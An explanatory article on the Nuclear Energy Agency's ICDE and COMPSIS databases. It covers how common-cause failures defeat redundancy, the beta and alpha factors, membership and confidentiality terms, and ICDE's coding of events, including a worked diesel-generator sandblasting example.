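# The Nuclear Energy Agency's shared databases on common-cause and computer-system failures (ICDE and COMPSIS)

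## Why redundant equipment fails together and why countries pool the records

The International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) is a database where nine countries record events in which several pieces of safety equipment in a nuclear power plant failed, or began to fail, from a shared cause. A smaller project, Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS), collected faults in digital control systems from 2005 to 2011. Both are projects of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Countries share these records because the events are so rare that each country sees few of them, yet estimates of a plant's accident risk depend heavily on how often they occur.

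### How a shared cause defeats redundancy

Nuclear plants guard against equipment failure partly through redundancy, which means having more equipment than the job needs. If one pump can deliver enough cooling water after an accident, the designers may install two, three or four, and the plant keeps its cooling as long as one of them starts.

Redundant equipment is less likely to fail together because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If a standby pump fails to start once in 1,000 demands, two such pumps will both fail once in a million demands, provided that the failure of one doesn't affect the chance that the other fails. With a third independent pump, all three fail together once in a billion demands.

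Redundant pumps may not fail independently, because they are usually near copies of each other, stand in the same building, and are maintained by the same people using the same manual. *Common Cause Failures*, by the reliability engineer Marvin Rausand, gives the example of two sensors that detect dangerously high pressure. Either can break by itself, but a technician can also miscalibrate both, or solids can plug the pressure tap they share, and then the second sensor provides no backup. These are common-cause failures (CCFs), in which two or more components fail at the same time, or nearly so, as a direct result of one shared cause.

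The simplest way to quantify the problem is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part, λ = λ_I + λ_C, and beta is the shared fraction, λ_C / λ. Beta is therefore the probability that when one pump fails, the rest of its group fails from the same cause. If beta is 0.05 and each pump still fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the probability that a shared cause disables both pumps on a given demand is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. Independent failures that happen to coincide add a little under 1 in a million, so the total is about 5.1 in 100,000, some fifty times the figure for fully independent pumps.

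In the beta-factor model, a third pump barely helps. The chance of three separate failures falls to about one in a billion, but the chance of a shared failure doesn't change, so the total drops by less than 2 percent. As Rausand points out, the model assumes that a failure hits either one component or all of them, whereas real causes often disable two pumps out of three. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, count 267 such partial CCFs in the database and 173 complete ones, in which every component in the group failed. A third or fourth pump therefore helps more than the model implies, though far less than it would if the pumps failed independently.

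The value of 0.05 is only an illustration and is probably too high for pumps in American plants. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the alpha factor, which is the share of failure events that involve a given number of components. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, it gives an alpha factor of 0.0107 for events that disable both pumps. Out of 1,000 failure events, about 11 disable both pumps and 989 disable one. That makes 1,011 individual pump failures, of which 22 were shared, so beta is roughly 0.02. Even at that value, the two pumps in the example would fail together about twenty times as often as independent pumps.

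### What a probabilistic safety assessment needs

These figures go into a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which American engineers call a probabilistic risk assessment. This model combines the failure probabilities of individual pieces of equipment into the probability of an accident. Analysts begin with events that could start an accident, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each would happen. For each starting event they draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system needed to respond, according to whether the system works or fails. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to particular pumps, valves and power supplies. Some paths through the event tree end with the reactor safe and others with a damaged core. The analysts work out how often each damaging path would occur. They then add up the frequencies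 of all the paths that lead to the same outcome, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, explains.

Analysts enter a shared failure in the fault tree as a separate event, alongside the individual failures of each pump, and it can easily outweigh them. Suppose a certain pipe break happens once in 1,000 years and only the two pumps stand between it and core damage. If the pumps fail independently, that path contributes one core-damage accident in a billion years. With a beta of 0.05, it contributes about fifty in the same period. An analyst who leaves out shared causes will make a similar error in every system that relies on redundancy, and these tend to be the systems that matter most.

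Analysts brought shared failures into such studies in 1975, at first using numbers that critics thought had very little support. Rausand names three ways to set a beta factor: expert judgement, a checklist, or an estimate from observed failures. The best-known checklist belongs to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as how far apart the components are, whether they use different technology and how well the staff are trained. Together, the answers give a beta between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic that decides whether to act, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for the equipment that carries out the action. For a pair of shutdown valves as reliable as the pumps above, raising beta from 1 percent to 10 percent makes the loss of both about nine times as likely. A checklist can place a plant within the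 range, but only counts of real failures can show whether the range is right.

### Why one country cannot supply the figures

Such counts grow slowly. ICDE tracks groups of similar components that do the same job in the same system of one plant, and it calls each group an observed population. One group observed for one year is one group-year. Chatri and colleagues report 2,197 events in about 209,000 group-years, where an event means that a shared cause impaired at least two components in a group, even if none of them failed outright. At that rate, about 0.010 events per group-year, an average group would have about one event in a century.

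A country that monitors 40 groups of one type of component, such as pumps, can expect 0.4 events a year at the average rate, or one every two and a half years. If events occur at random, a count of n has an uncertainty of about √n, so ten events give the rate to within roughly 30 percent and a hundred to within 10 percent. The country would need 25 years to record ten events and 250 years to record a hundred.

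Most of those events would also be mild. Only 173 of the 2,197 were complete CCFs, which leave a plant without the function altogether. That is one in about 1,200 group-years, so the country, with its 40 groups, would wait about 30 years for its first complete CCF and about 300 years for its tenth. Its groups would have to run for more than 5,000 years to match the experience now in the ICDE database.

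The wait for an event varies with the equipment. Emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid fails, had 394 events in 7,259 group-years, about five times the average rate. Heat exchangers had 59 in 16,997 group-years, a third of the average. Combining all of a country's equipment into one figure would not solve the shortage of events, because the shared fraction of failures also differs by type. Ma and colleagues found that typical alpha factors for pumps are 40 to 70 percent below an all-equipment average, while those for strainers, the screens that keep debris out of water systems, are two to three times above it.

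Even the United States, which has more reactors than any other country, now records few CCF events. Ma and colleagues count 164 in American plants from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020, a drop from about 33 a year to about 3. Complete CCFs fell from 25 to 2 between the same periods. The plants have presumably improved, but with so few events the estimates are harder to make, and Ma and colleagues think analysts may need a new method.

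Countries share records to learn how failures happen as well as to count them. In *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, the NEA argues that one country's experience cannot cover all the relevant ways in which shared failures come about, and a plant has little reason to guard against a mechanism that nobody there has encountered. Chatri and colleagues, for example, report that complete common-cause failures come mostly from human actions in the design or operation of components, and less from manufacturing defects. A country with only three or four complete failures on file could hardly have established that from its own records.

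The plants in a common pool differ in design, maintenance and regulation, so a failure rate averaged across them may not fit any one plant well. Still, a country with a small fleet seems to have little alternative to pooling its records.

### What stood in the way

By the early 1990s many countries were already collecting their own data on common-cause failures. Kreuser and Johanson's *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* names two obstacles to simply exchanging these data. One was that countries had different criteria for which events to collect and how to interpret them. Chatri and colleagues note that operators in one country may have to report a minor impairment that operators in another may leave out. If the first country then shows twice as many events as the second, it is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether the plants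 differ or only the reporting rules.

The other obstacle was language. Engineers wrote up events in their own language, so an analyst in Tokyo could make little use of even a careful account in Finnish. The written account is the part an outsider most needs, because judging whether two valves stuck for the same reason depends on the description of what the maintenance crew found.

Besides translation, the countries needed a common definition of the events, a common way of coding them, and terms on which operators would release maintenance records that they normally treat as confidential.

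### The NEA and its shared databases

The NEA is a semi-autonomous agency based just outside Paris, and it had 33 member countries in 2018. It helps them co-operate on the science, technology and law behind the safe use of nuclear energy. Alongside its standing committees, it runs joint projects in which interested countries share the cost of studying a question. According to the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*, members have completed close to 50 of these in nuclear safety. Many are experiments, such as tests of how fuel behaves in an accident, and some are shared databases of operating experience.

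An international working group began preparing the ICDE database in August 1994. The NEA's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations formally approved the project in 1997 (ICDE Project, 2023), and the agency has run it since 1998. The project works in phases of a few years, each under its own agreement. Eight phases had ended by December 2022, the ninth runs to December 2026, and the members are preparing a tenth that would last until 2030.

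ICDE's present members are Canada, Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, which together operate 202 reactor units, about 48 percent of the world's total. Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom were also members in the 2011 to 2014 phase. The central budget is 155,000 euros a year. Each country also pays for its own data collection, which Kreuser and Johanson say generally costs much more than running the database. A country that submits its full records for one type of component over a given period can see all of ICDE's records for that component and period, however few plants it has.

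COMPSIS ran from January 2005 to December 2011, and ICDE later took over its subject. The two projects shared the same reasoning. NEA's *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project* explains that hardware and software faults in safety-critical computer systems are rare, and that most countries had not seen enough to draw conclusions.

Countries also share reports on individual nuclear events and their lessons through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which the NEA runs with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Member states submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*. Unlike the IRS, ICDE also records the groups of components in which nothing went wrong, and for how many years, so analysts can divide events by exposure to get a rate. COMPSIS differed from the IRS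 by taking only faults in computer-based systems and recording them in one structured format, as a basis for national risk analysis.

Chatri and colleagues say ICDE's success led to further NEA exchanges. The Fire Incidents Records Exchange (FIRE) has collected records of fires at nuclear plants since 2002. An exchange on piping failures started the same year, and in 2011 it became part of the Component Operational Experience, Degradation and Ageing Programme (CODAP), which tracks how pipes and other components wear out.

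## Agreeing who contributes, who may look and what stays confidential

Plant operators release maintenance records to ICDE under a written agreement that limits who may read them, and the participating organisations sign a new agreement for each phase. The agreements are internal, but ICDE's *Project introduction* repeats the clauses on joining, and the full terms of two sister projects are public. The COMPSIS terms for 2008 to 2010 are an appendix to a progress report, NEA (2008), and the terms of CODAP, the exchange on worn pipes and components, are in NEA's *OECD Component Operational Experience, Degradation and Ageing Programme (CODAP)* (2015). ICDE's clauses on joining match those of COMPSIS almost word for word, so the COMPSIS terms are probably a good guide to the rest of ICDE's agreement.

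### Who runs the exchange

Any government in the NEA may join ICDE or propose a national agency or private organisation to join instead. The applicant approaches the Management Board, on which every member country has a seat, and all existing members must consent. The applicant then accepts the terms in a letter to the NEA's Director-General and pays an entry fee. COMPSIS charged new signatories an entry fee of 30,000 euros. Associate members, who contributed data but had no vote, paid 10,000.

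Each country's national coordinator sits on the Board and supplies that country's data. According to Chatri and colleagues, the Board meets twice a year to approve the budget, choose topics for analysis, oversee the operating agent and prepare the next agreement. It also decides which information becomes public, so the coordinators who supply the data control how much of it the public sees.

The regulator itself takes part in six of the nine member countries: Canada, Finland, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Technical bodies represent the other three. Germany is represented by GRS, a reactor safety organisation, and Czechia by the research institute ÚJV Řež. France's member was the radiation protection institute IRSN, which has since become part of the French regulator. A regulator can order its plants to report serious events, but it may need the operators' goodwill to learn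 of the minor ones that ICDE also collects. The Spanish regulator, CSN, signed a collaboration agreement with the electricity companies' association, UNESA, for Spain's part in the sixth phase, according to BOE (2018), Spain's official gazette.

The operating agent is AFRY, a Swedish engineering consultancy that has done the job under various names since the project began. The NEA normally renews its contract one year at a time. AFRY runs the database, checks that every entry follows the coding guidelines, and goes over the facts with the coordinator who submitted it. Under the project's rules, an event's data should change only after that coordinator has reviewed it.

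Members pay into an NEA account that funds the operating agent and the NEA secretariat. If the nine members split the 155,000 euros a year equally, each pays about 17,000. COMPSIS members paid 10,000 euros each, which fits the 80,000 a year that NEA News gives for the project's eight members in 2011. CODAP members paid 5,000 each. For a national regulator, these sums are small compared with the staff time that data collection takes.

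### Completeness in exchange for access

Countries get access to ICDE data by contributing complete data of their own with comparable coverage, which NEA's *Summary of Phase VII of the International Common-Cause Data Exchange Project* (2019) defines as the same component types and the same observation periods. For example, a country that submits all its experience with emergency diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can see every other contributor's diesel records for those years, even if it runs few plants and found few failures. It can't see the pump records, or the diesel records for 2011, until it has supplied its own. COMPSIS's terms similarly opened its database to organisations "that have actually contributed data with a comparable coverage".

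The rule favours small countries. The Netherlands, a member until 2022, had one power reactor, but by filing complete records it could get the same access to the database as the United States, which had about a hundred. If access had depended on the number of events reported, the Netherlands would have seen very little. Countries would also have had a reason to add doubtful cases, and those with the most reliable equipment would have had the least access.

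Complete data also include the groups of equipment that never failed. If countries left these out, the calculated failure rate would be too high. The guidelines for each component type set a minimum period that the data must cover, so that a country cannot send only a convenient year or two.

The rule does less to improve the quality of entries. A contributor gets the same access for a two-line account of a failed pump as for a thorough one. Chatri and colleagues found that the detail on safety culture, or how a plant's staff and managers treat safety, varies considerably between events. CODAP's terms are looser on quantity, since its members decide case by case how much data a newcomer must supply before getting full access.

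The rule has also not prevented a decline in submissions. In the phase VII summary, the NEA called the decline significant and said that getting countries to provide more data was a great challenge. Submissions may have fallen partly because members gain less from each further year of data they submit. The number of events fell after 2000, so a member that has already exchanged its records up to 2010 can see most of them. Adding another year means searching all the records again and gives access to only a few new cases from the other members.

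### Whether anyone would notice a false claim

Every participant must formally state that its data are complete, and analysts rely on that statement when they calculate failure rates from the records. Other members have few ways to test it. The operating agent can check the entries it receives but can't see the ones a coordinator left out, and each country reviews its own data under its own quality programme. The COMPSIS terms let the steering group, that project's equivalent of the Management Board, audit the operating agent at any time, but gave it no right to audit participants and set no penalty for incomplete data. The group could refuse access only by deciding that a country's coverage wasn't comparable.

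One possible test for unreported events is to compare a country's event rate with everyone else's. Suppose a country reports on ten groups of diesel generators for 20 years, or 200 group-years. At the pooled rate for diesels, about one event in 18 group-years, it should have had about 11. If events occur at random, a country with average equipment would report two or fewer only about once in 700 cases, so a report of two would deserve some questions. But if the country had eleven events and left out four, the total of seven would not stand out, because chance alone produces seven or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

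The comparison is almost useless for equipment that rarely fails. At the pooled rate for heat exchangers, 200 group-years should produce an average of 0.7 events, so about half of the countries that report every event would have none to report. Even a low count of diesel failures proves little, because the country may have better generators or, as Chatri and colleagues note, a higher threshold for reporting minor faults.

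Members could also check public reports for events missing from ICDE. This would probably expose a country that had left out a complete failure of its diesels, because such a failure would normally be reported to the regulator. It would miss most milder cases, because ICDE deliberately collects data at a lower level than public event reports or the IRS.

A deliberate lie seems unlikely in any case. A country that hid its failures would save some work and perhaps some embarrassment, but its own analysts would have to use a failure rate they knew was too low. It is more likely that a coordinator would sign the statement without knowing that a plant's maintenance staff had logged a fault under the wrong heading, or that nobody had noticed that two repairs had the same cause.

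### What stays confidential

ICDE sorts its material into three levels of access. Anyone can read the public reports, and the NEA also publishes the coding guidelines. Only the Board and people working on ICDE in the member countries have the password to the working documents, such as agreements and procedures. ICDE treats the event records as proprietary, and only organisations covered by the terms and conditions can see them.

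When ICDE uses a real event as an example in a public report, it removes the plant's name, the system codes and the dates. The final COMPSIS report does much the same. It describes how a maintenance technician accidentally shone a flashlight into the end of a fibre-optic cable, which disabled a voltage controller and shut down the plant's main generator. Readers can learn the lesson about open cable ends, but they can't identify the plant or look up what the operator reported at the time.

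Under the COMPSIS terms, all data in the database counted as "Confidential-COMPSIS Project" unless someone had marked it otherwise, and anyone who extracted a record had to put that label on it. National coordinators were responsible for protecting the rights in the information they supplied, including any legal arrangements needed in their own country. The operating agent could not pass proprietary information to anyone outside the project, even after the agreement ended. Coordinators could also hide a plant's identity from other members by entering it as anonymous.

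A country that withdrew from COMPSIS could not remove its data, which remained under the same protection. Members also needed the steering group's approval to publish any paper that discussed the project's data or findings.

CODAP's members chose somewhat less strict rules. They must notify the project before publishing a paper about its data, but they don't need its approval. Under the terms, data owners can still give their data to anyone they wish. A member who wants to pass another country's records to an outside body needs the group's consent and a non-disclosure agreement.

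ICDE's members can use the records freely in their own work. Idaho National Laboratory's *International Common-Cause Failures*, a page for American analysts, adds only that members are expected to use the data in probabilistic safety assessments. A member's published risk study may therefore contain a number derived from ICDE events that its readers can't examine.

### Whether the secrecy is worth its cost

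According to NEA's *ICDE Project Report* (2025), "the confidentiality of the data is a prerequisite of operating the project". Chatri and colleagues say an exchange like ICDE needs a legal framework to protect proprietary data, enough countries to form a critical mass, national work to collect detailed data, and a long-term commitment.

The claim is plausible but untested, because no one has run an open version of ICDE. Most ICDE events are mild, and operators can often keep such cases to themselves. The records describe mistakes by the operator's own staff and defects in a supplier's equipment. An operator who expected them to appear in a newspaper would have good reason to send only what the law requires, and ICDE would then contain little that wasn't already public.

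Removing the plant's name might not be enough to reassure operators. People in the industry could often identify the plant from the reactor type, system, number of components and manufacturer given in a detailed record. If a country has only one reactor, naming the country would be enough to identify the plant.

The argument for confidentiality is weaker for COMPSIS. Its data were mostly licensee event reports, according to the NEA, and the American ones are public. For those, the terms protected only the categories that analysts had assigned to each event, and outsiders could have learned from these without harm to any operator. The COMPSIS guidelines include a worked example with its codes, for an event on 10 May 2000 in which false signals blocked a reactor's control rods. They also describe the event, so readers can dispute its classification as a common-cause failure.

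Outsiders can work out a failure rate for diesel generators from ICDE's published totals, but they can't look at any of its 2,197 events to judge whether two generators really failed from one shared cause. The problem grows when analysts have to interpret the records. For a study of safety culture, they picked 142 events and graded how sure they were that each weakness had been present, giving a weight of 1 to the clearest cases, 0.5 to very likely ones and 0.1 to those with only some support. An outsider who thinks the analysts were too quick to blame safety culture can't redo the grading.

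Experts from nine countries can still read one another's entries, and NEA committees review the reports before publication, though reviewers from countries outside ICDE can't open the underlying records. Chatri and colleagues also report that trial estimates for diesels and pumps were close to values in two other published sources, a German data collection and a Nordic handbook called the C-book. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the NEA names the C-book as an application of ICDE data, so the C-book is not fully independent of ICDE.

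Outsiders also get the reports late. The NEA's safety committee approved the summary of phase VIII at its meeting on 1 and 2 December 2022, and the NEA published it on 17 June 2025, two and a half years later. Other reports took longer. ICDE dates its updated study of safety and relief valves to 2020, but it came out in 2024. ICDE dates its study of human errors made before an accident to 2022, but it came out in November 2025. A study of failures at several reactors on one site, which ICDE dates to 2019, came out in November 2022.

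For a new type of equipment, according to Chatri and colleagues, moving from the first draft of the guidelines to the exchange of data takes 1.5 to 2 years, and publishing the final report takes another 2 to 4 years. The public may wait up to six years after work begins, while members can use the data as soon as they have exchanged it. Outsiders can ask the operating agent for a draft of a report whose publication is delayed.

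Secrecy probably doesn't cause most of the delay. The NEA published the phase VII summary under the same confidentiality rules in June 2019, about five months after that phase ended. The phase VIII summary gives no access to the event records either, and the committee had already approved it, so the NEA seems to have spent the time on its own editing and publishing. Secrecy does make the delay matter more, because outsiders can't see the database and have only the reports to go on.

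### Who has joined and left

Membership fell from 12 countries in phase VII to 9 in phase IX. The United Kingdom had left by the time phase VII began.

| Phase | Years | Members | Left since the previous phase | Reactor units reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VII | 2015–2018 | 12 | United Kingdom | 281 |
| VIII | 2019–2022 | 10 | Korea, Spain | 282 |
| IX | 2023–2026 | 9 | Netherlands | 202 |

Spain's departure from ICDE is a little unclear. CSN, the Spanish regulator, mentioned continuing in ICDE in its report on the 68th meeting of the NEA's safety committee, which probably took place during phase VIII. However, neither the NEA's member list for that phase nor its current list includes a Spanish member.

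The reported fall from 282 units to 202 between two phases reflects about a decade of changes, because the 282 was apparently an old count that the NEA had reused. The NEA gave the same capacity, 275,864 megawatts, for phase VII, when Korea and Spain were members, and for phase VIII, after they had left. The breakdown by reactor type is also identical and adds up to 282 in both reports, though the first gives the total as 281.

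Neither the NEA nor Chatri and colleagues explain the fall, but the sizes of the national fleets suggest a rough explanation. In about 2017, Korea had 24 reactors, Spain seven and the Netherlands one, so their departures account for around 32 of the 80 lost units. Most of the others are in countries that are still members. Germany closed its last eight reactors between about 2017 and April 2023. Japan probably accounts for more than 25, some closed for good and others idle since the 2011 Fukushima accident. Closures in the United States, Sweden, Canada and Switzerland make up most of the rest.

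The newer world total seems to leave out idle reactors that the older one included. The phase VII summary gives 281 units as 63 percent of the world's reactors, which implies a total of about 446. Chatri and colleagues report 202 units as 48 percent, which implies about 421. The idle Japanese reactors would explain most of the difference.

Korea and Spain have left ICDE, but if its agreement has the same clause as the COMPSIS terms, their existing records remain in the database and only new ones have stopped. Closed reactors can still contribute for a while, because some safety equipment has to keep working during the early years of decommissioning. ICDE collects those records under a separate code, since the equipment runs under different conditions. Germany therefore remains a member with no reactor in operation, and it can still exchange data on pumps and generators after a plant shuts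 down.

The NEA has not said which countries will sign up for the tenth phase, which is due to start in January 2027. Each phase needs a new agreement, so a country can leave by not signing the next one.

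## Deciding what counts as a common-cause event and coding it

Pooling records from nine countries works only if analysts in each country would record the same failure in the same way. ICDE's rules for this are in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's public manual, *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) General Coding Guidelines* (2012), which has a general part and an annex for each of nine types of equipment. The first public edition, *ICDE General Coding Guidelines*, appeared in 2004, and Chatri and colleagues cite a fifth issue, dated April 2026. The central definitions of a CCF and an ICDE event have stayed the same throughout, though some of the codes may have changed since 2012.

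Each country's national coordinator codes that country's events, starting from the plant's account of what failed. The coordinator first decides whether an event belongs in the database.

### Which events belong in the database

The manual takes its definition of a CCF from an NRC handbook, which requires the failures to coincide or to fall "within a short time interval". The class of ICDE events is wider. It includes events in which a shared cause impairs two or more components in performing a specific function, and the impairment exists over a "relevant time interval". An impaired component may have failed completely, be degraded, or have only an incipient fault, which would get worse if left uncorrected.

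The relevant time interval is two inspection periods for the kind of fault in question or, if the coder doesn't know the period, one scheduled outage. Suppose a plant tests each diesel generator every four weeks, which makes the interval eight weeks. If mechanics find a cracked fuel pipe on one generator in early March and another with the same cause on a second generator in early April, the two cracks make an ICDE event. If they find the second crack in September, the cracks don't qualify, because the second generator has passed several tests in the meantime. Only tests that could have revealed the fault count, so a flaw that routine tests can't detect may still qualify when found much later.

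The coder also needs to know where a component ends. For ICDE, an emergency diesel generator includes the engine and its exhaust, the electrical generator and its output breaker, the permanently connected fuel tanks, and the lubrication, cooling and compressed-air starting systems. It also includes the control logic, the room ventilation and the combustion air. The plant's service water, which carries heat away from the generator's cooling system, is outside this boundary, except for the valve that controls its flow to the generator. Risk analysts normally model a loss of service water as a separate event, so also recording it as a diesel CCF would count it twice.

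Analysts don't always agree on which shared causes to model separately. For example, steam from leaking check valves can disable emergency feedwater pumps. Some risk studies model this directly, while others include it in the general estimate for common-cause failures.

An event boundary then defines what a component must be unable to do to count as failed. A diesel generator has to start and supply power when the plant loses its off-site supply, and to start and be ready to take load after a loss-of-coolant accident. Any condition that prevents either is a failure. A missed test is not a failure if the generator could have started on an emergency signal, and a breach of earthquake or electrical-separation rules is not a failure unless something actually failed. A generator that starts more slowly than the test procedure allows has not failed if it starts before a relay stops the attempt.

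Finally, the coder decides which components the cause could have reached. ICDE calls these the exposed population, which can be smaller than the observed population. If a plant has four generators and mechanics fitted faulty fuel pumps to two of them, the observed population is four and the exposed population is two.

### Why ICDE records impairments

ICDE also records events short of outright failure, because outright failures alone would give it little to analyse. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators in Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) covers 224 diesel events from 1977 to 2012, of which only 23 were complete common-cause failures and 16 were partial. The other 185 were milder or less clearly connected.

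The milder events show how a complete failure could start. In May 2013 ICDE's members held a workshop on diesel generator events in which every exposed generator was impaired to some degree. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's report on the workshop (2017) covers 142 of these events. For each one, analysts asked what had prevented, or could have prevented, all the generators from failing. The most common answer, in 23 percent of cases, was that the fault had developed slowly enough for staff to find it first. A plant that tested less often might have lost every generator to the same fault. Analysts can also use the milder events, at reduced weight, to estimate failure probabilities.

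Because incipient faults are included, the event count depends partly on how cautious a plant is. If one generator fails and the plant replaces the same part on the others as a precaution, coders following the manual mark the others as incipient, even though they never failed. A plant that readily replaces parts may therefore appear to have more ICDE events than an identical plant that waits.

### The fields of a record

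ICDE keeps separate records for groups of equipment and for events. The group record gives the plant, the system, the manufacturer, the number of components and the dates of observation. It also shows how often the plant tests each component and whether it staggers the tests.

The group record also includes the number of independent failures, which are those without a shared cause. The coordinator marks this number as an actual count, an average for similar plants, or an estimate from a generic failure rate. Some of the independent failure counts in ICDE are therefore calculated, which matters for alpha factors because they compare shared failures with independent ones.

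An event record begins with a written description, followed by the coder's reasons for treating the event as a common-cause event, which the manual describes as subjective. The coder then fills in the fields below. An event that affects several plants needs a separate record for each plant, and an event with two failure modes needs a record for each mode.

| Field | What it records | Permitted values |
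|---|---|---|
| Failure mode (diesels) | The function that the components failed to perform | Failure to start (FS); failure to run (FR); in several countries also failure to stop (FC) |
| Root cause | Why a component failed | Design, manufacture or construction (D); abnormal environmental stress (A); human actions (H); maintenance (M); inadequate procedure (P); internal to the component (I); state of another component (C); other (O); unknown (U) |
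| Coupling factor | What exposed several components to the same cause | Hardware (H): component design (HC), system design (HS), manufacturing or installation quality (HQ). Operational (O): maintenance or test schedule (OMS), procedure (OMP) or staff (OMF), operating procedure (OP) or staff (OF). Environmental (E): internal (EI), external (EE). Unknown (U) |
| Impairment vector | The state of each exposed component | Complete failure (C); degraded (D); incipient (I); working (W) |
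| Shared cause factor | How surely the impairments had one cause | High; Medium; Low; No |
| Time factor | How close together the impairments were | High; Medium; Low |
| Detection method | How staff found each fault | Walkdown (MW); control room (MC); maintenance or test (MA); test during operation (TI), annual overhaul (TA) or in a laboratory (TL); unscheduled test (TU); real demand (DE); unknown (U) |
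| Corrective action | What the plant did to prevent a repeat | Administrative or procedure controls (A); maintenance or operation practices (B); design modification (C); diversity (D); separation (E); test and maintenance policies (F); fixing the component (G); other (O); unknown (U) |

The code letters mean different things in different fields. For example, D means a design fault under root cause, a degraded component in the impairment vector, and added diversity under corrective action.

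Bearing wear illustrates the difference between root cause and coupling factor. A worn bearing explains why one pump failed, but not why three failed in the same month. If the maintenance schedule left all three bearings in service too long, the root cause is internal to the component (I) and the coupling factor is the shared schedule (OMS). Replacing the bearings would address the root cause, but removing the coupling factor would require changing the schedule.

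The manual illustrates the impairment vector with pumps. A pump with hot bearings is degraded, because it can still do most of its job but is more likely to fail before finishing it. A pump with a leaking seal that hasn't yet affected its performance has an incipient fault. A hidden defect that would certainly have stopped the pump from working, such as a wiring error that prevents a start, counts as a complete failure even if nobody needed the pump at the time.

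The shared cause factor shows how confident the coder is that the failures have the same cause. In one of the manual's examples, three steam valves fail to open and have the same internal damage, so the factor is High. In another, two check valves bind, one apparently from wear and the other from misalignment after poor repair instructions. Misalignment could also have caused the wear in the first valve, so the factor is Medium. In a third, water gets into the motor oil of one cooling pump through a loose fitting, and another pump leaks because of a missing part. The factor is Low because it is only a guess that poor training in pipe fittings explains both.

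For failures to start, the time factor depends on the interval between tests. With a test every four weeks, impairments within the same four weeks get High, those between four and eight weeks apart get Medium, and those eight weeks apart get Low. For failures to run, the coder uses the mission time, which is how long the risk study requires the generator to run. Generators that failed within one mission time of each other get High. For standby equipment, coders count only the hours the machine ran, in tests and in real use.

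If the coder can work out when a fault arose, that date matters more than the date it was found. In one case, staff found temporary strainers left in several pipes, some during one refuelling outage and others a year later. The time factor is still High, because workers had left them all there at about the same time, during the plant's commissioning.

### Severity categories

The impairment vector and the two factors together determine how severe an event was. The NEA's summary of phase VIII lists six severity categories, and the diesel report gives the number of its 224 events in each.

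| Category | Requirement | Example with four generators | Diesel events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CCF | All C, with both factors High | CCCC | 23 |
| Partial CCF | At least two C but not all, with both factors High | CCDW | 16 |
| CCF impaired | At least one C and at least one D or I, but neither a complete nor a partial CCF | CDIW | 89 |
| Complete impairment | All D or I | DDII | 66 |
| Incipient impairment | Two or more D or I, no C and at least one W | DIWW | 21 |
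| Single impairment | Only one component impaired | DWWW | 6 |

The remaining three events involved no impairment. Like the single impairments, they are outside the definition of an ICDE event, but the manual lets analysts add such cases if they find them instructive.

The definitions don't cover every case. If all four generators fail but the time factor is only Medium, the event can't be a complete CCF. Strictly, it can't be "CCF impaired" either, because no generator is degraded or incipient. In May 2013 the database held 38 diesel events in which every exposed generator had failed, and in 12 of them at least one factor was below High.

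Analysts seem to put these cases under CCF impaired. The workshop report sorted the whole diesel database by vector alone and found 73 events in that category, while the later diesel report also applied the factors and found 89. The number of complete CCFs among diesels was 38, 26 or 23, depending on whether analysts applied the factors and when they counted.

### Coding the sandblasting event

The NEA has published two short accounts of what appears to be the same event. Dust from sandblasting outside a diesel building got into the generators' air supply, scored the sleeves in which the pistons move, and led to high pressure in the engines. Staff discovered the problem during testing and concluded that "both" generators would have been unable to do their job. The NEA lists the event as a complete CCF but hasn't published the codes for the individual fields, so most of them have to be inferred.

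| Field | Probable code | What the public accounts state |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed population | 2 | Both generators were affected; the size of the observed population is not stated |
| Failure mode | FR | Not stated; the engine damage suggests a failure to run |
| Root cause | H or A | Not stated |
| Coupling factor | EE, or a code from the operational group | Not stated |
| Impairment vector | CC | Follows from the listing as a complete CCF |
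| Shared cause factor | High | Follows from the same listing |
| Time factor | High | Follows from the same listing |
| Detection method | MA, TI, TA or TU | Testing, but not which kind |
| Corrective action | Unknown | Not stated |

The root cause is the hardest field to fill in. Dust beyond what the engine can tolerate fits abnormal environmental stress (A), but somebody also allowed sandblasting next to the air intakes while the plant relied on the generators, which fits human actions (H). The analysts who later reviewed the event attributed it to insufficient qualification or work control, which favours H. On corrective action, the NEA's summary suggests that pressure instruments could have prevented the event and that checks after maintenance could be better, but these are the analysts' recommendations and don't show what the plant did.

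Suppose instead that the building had four generators and all of them drew in the dust. If none can run, the plant has lost its emergency diesel power and the vector is CCCC. With both factors High, this is a complete CCF.

If two engines are ruined, a third has scored sleeves but can still carry most of its load, and the fourth is undamaged, the vector is CCDW. This is a partial CCF, again if both factors are High. That leaves the plant with one sound generator and one doubtful one. Whether they are enough depends on how many the plant needs, which the category doesn't reflect.

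Two engines were somewhat damaged and two only slightly worn, so the vector is DDII and the event is a complete impairment. Every generator could still do at least the major part of its job. But the dust reached all four, and if the work had lasted a few days longer, they might all have failed completely (CCCC).

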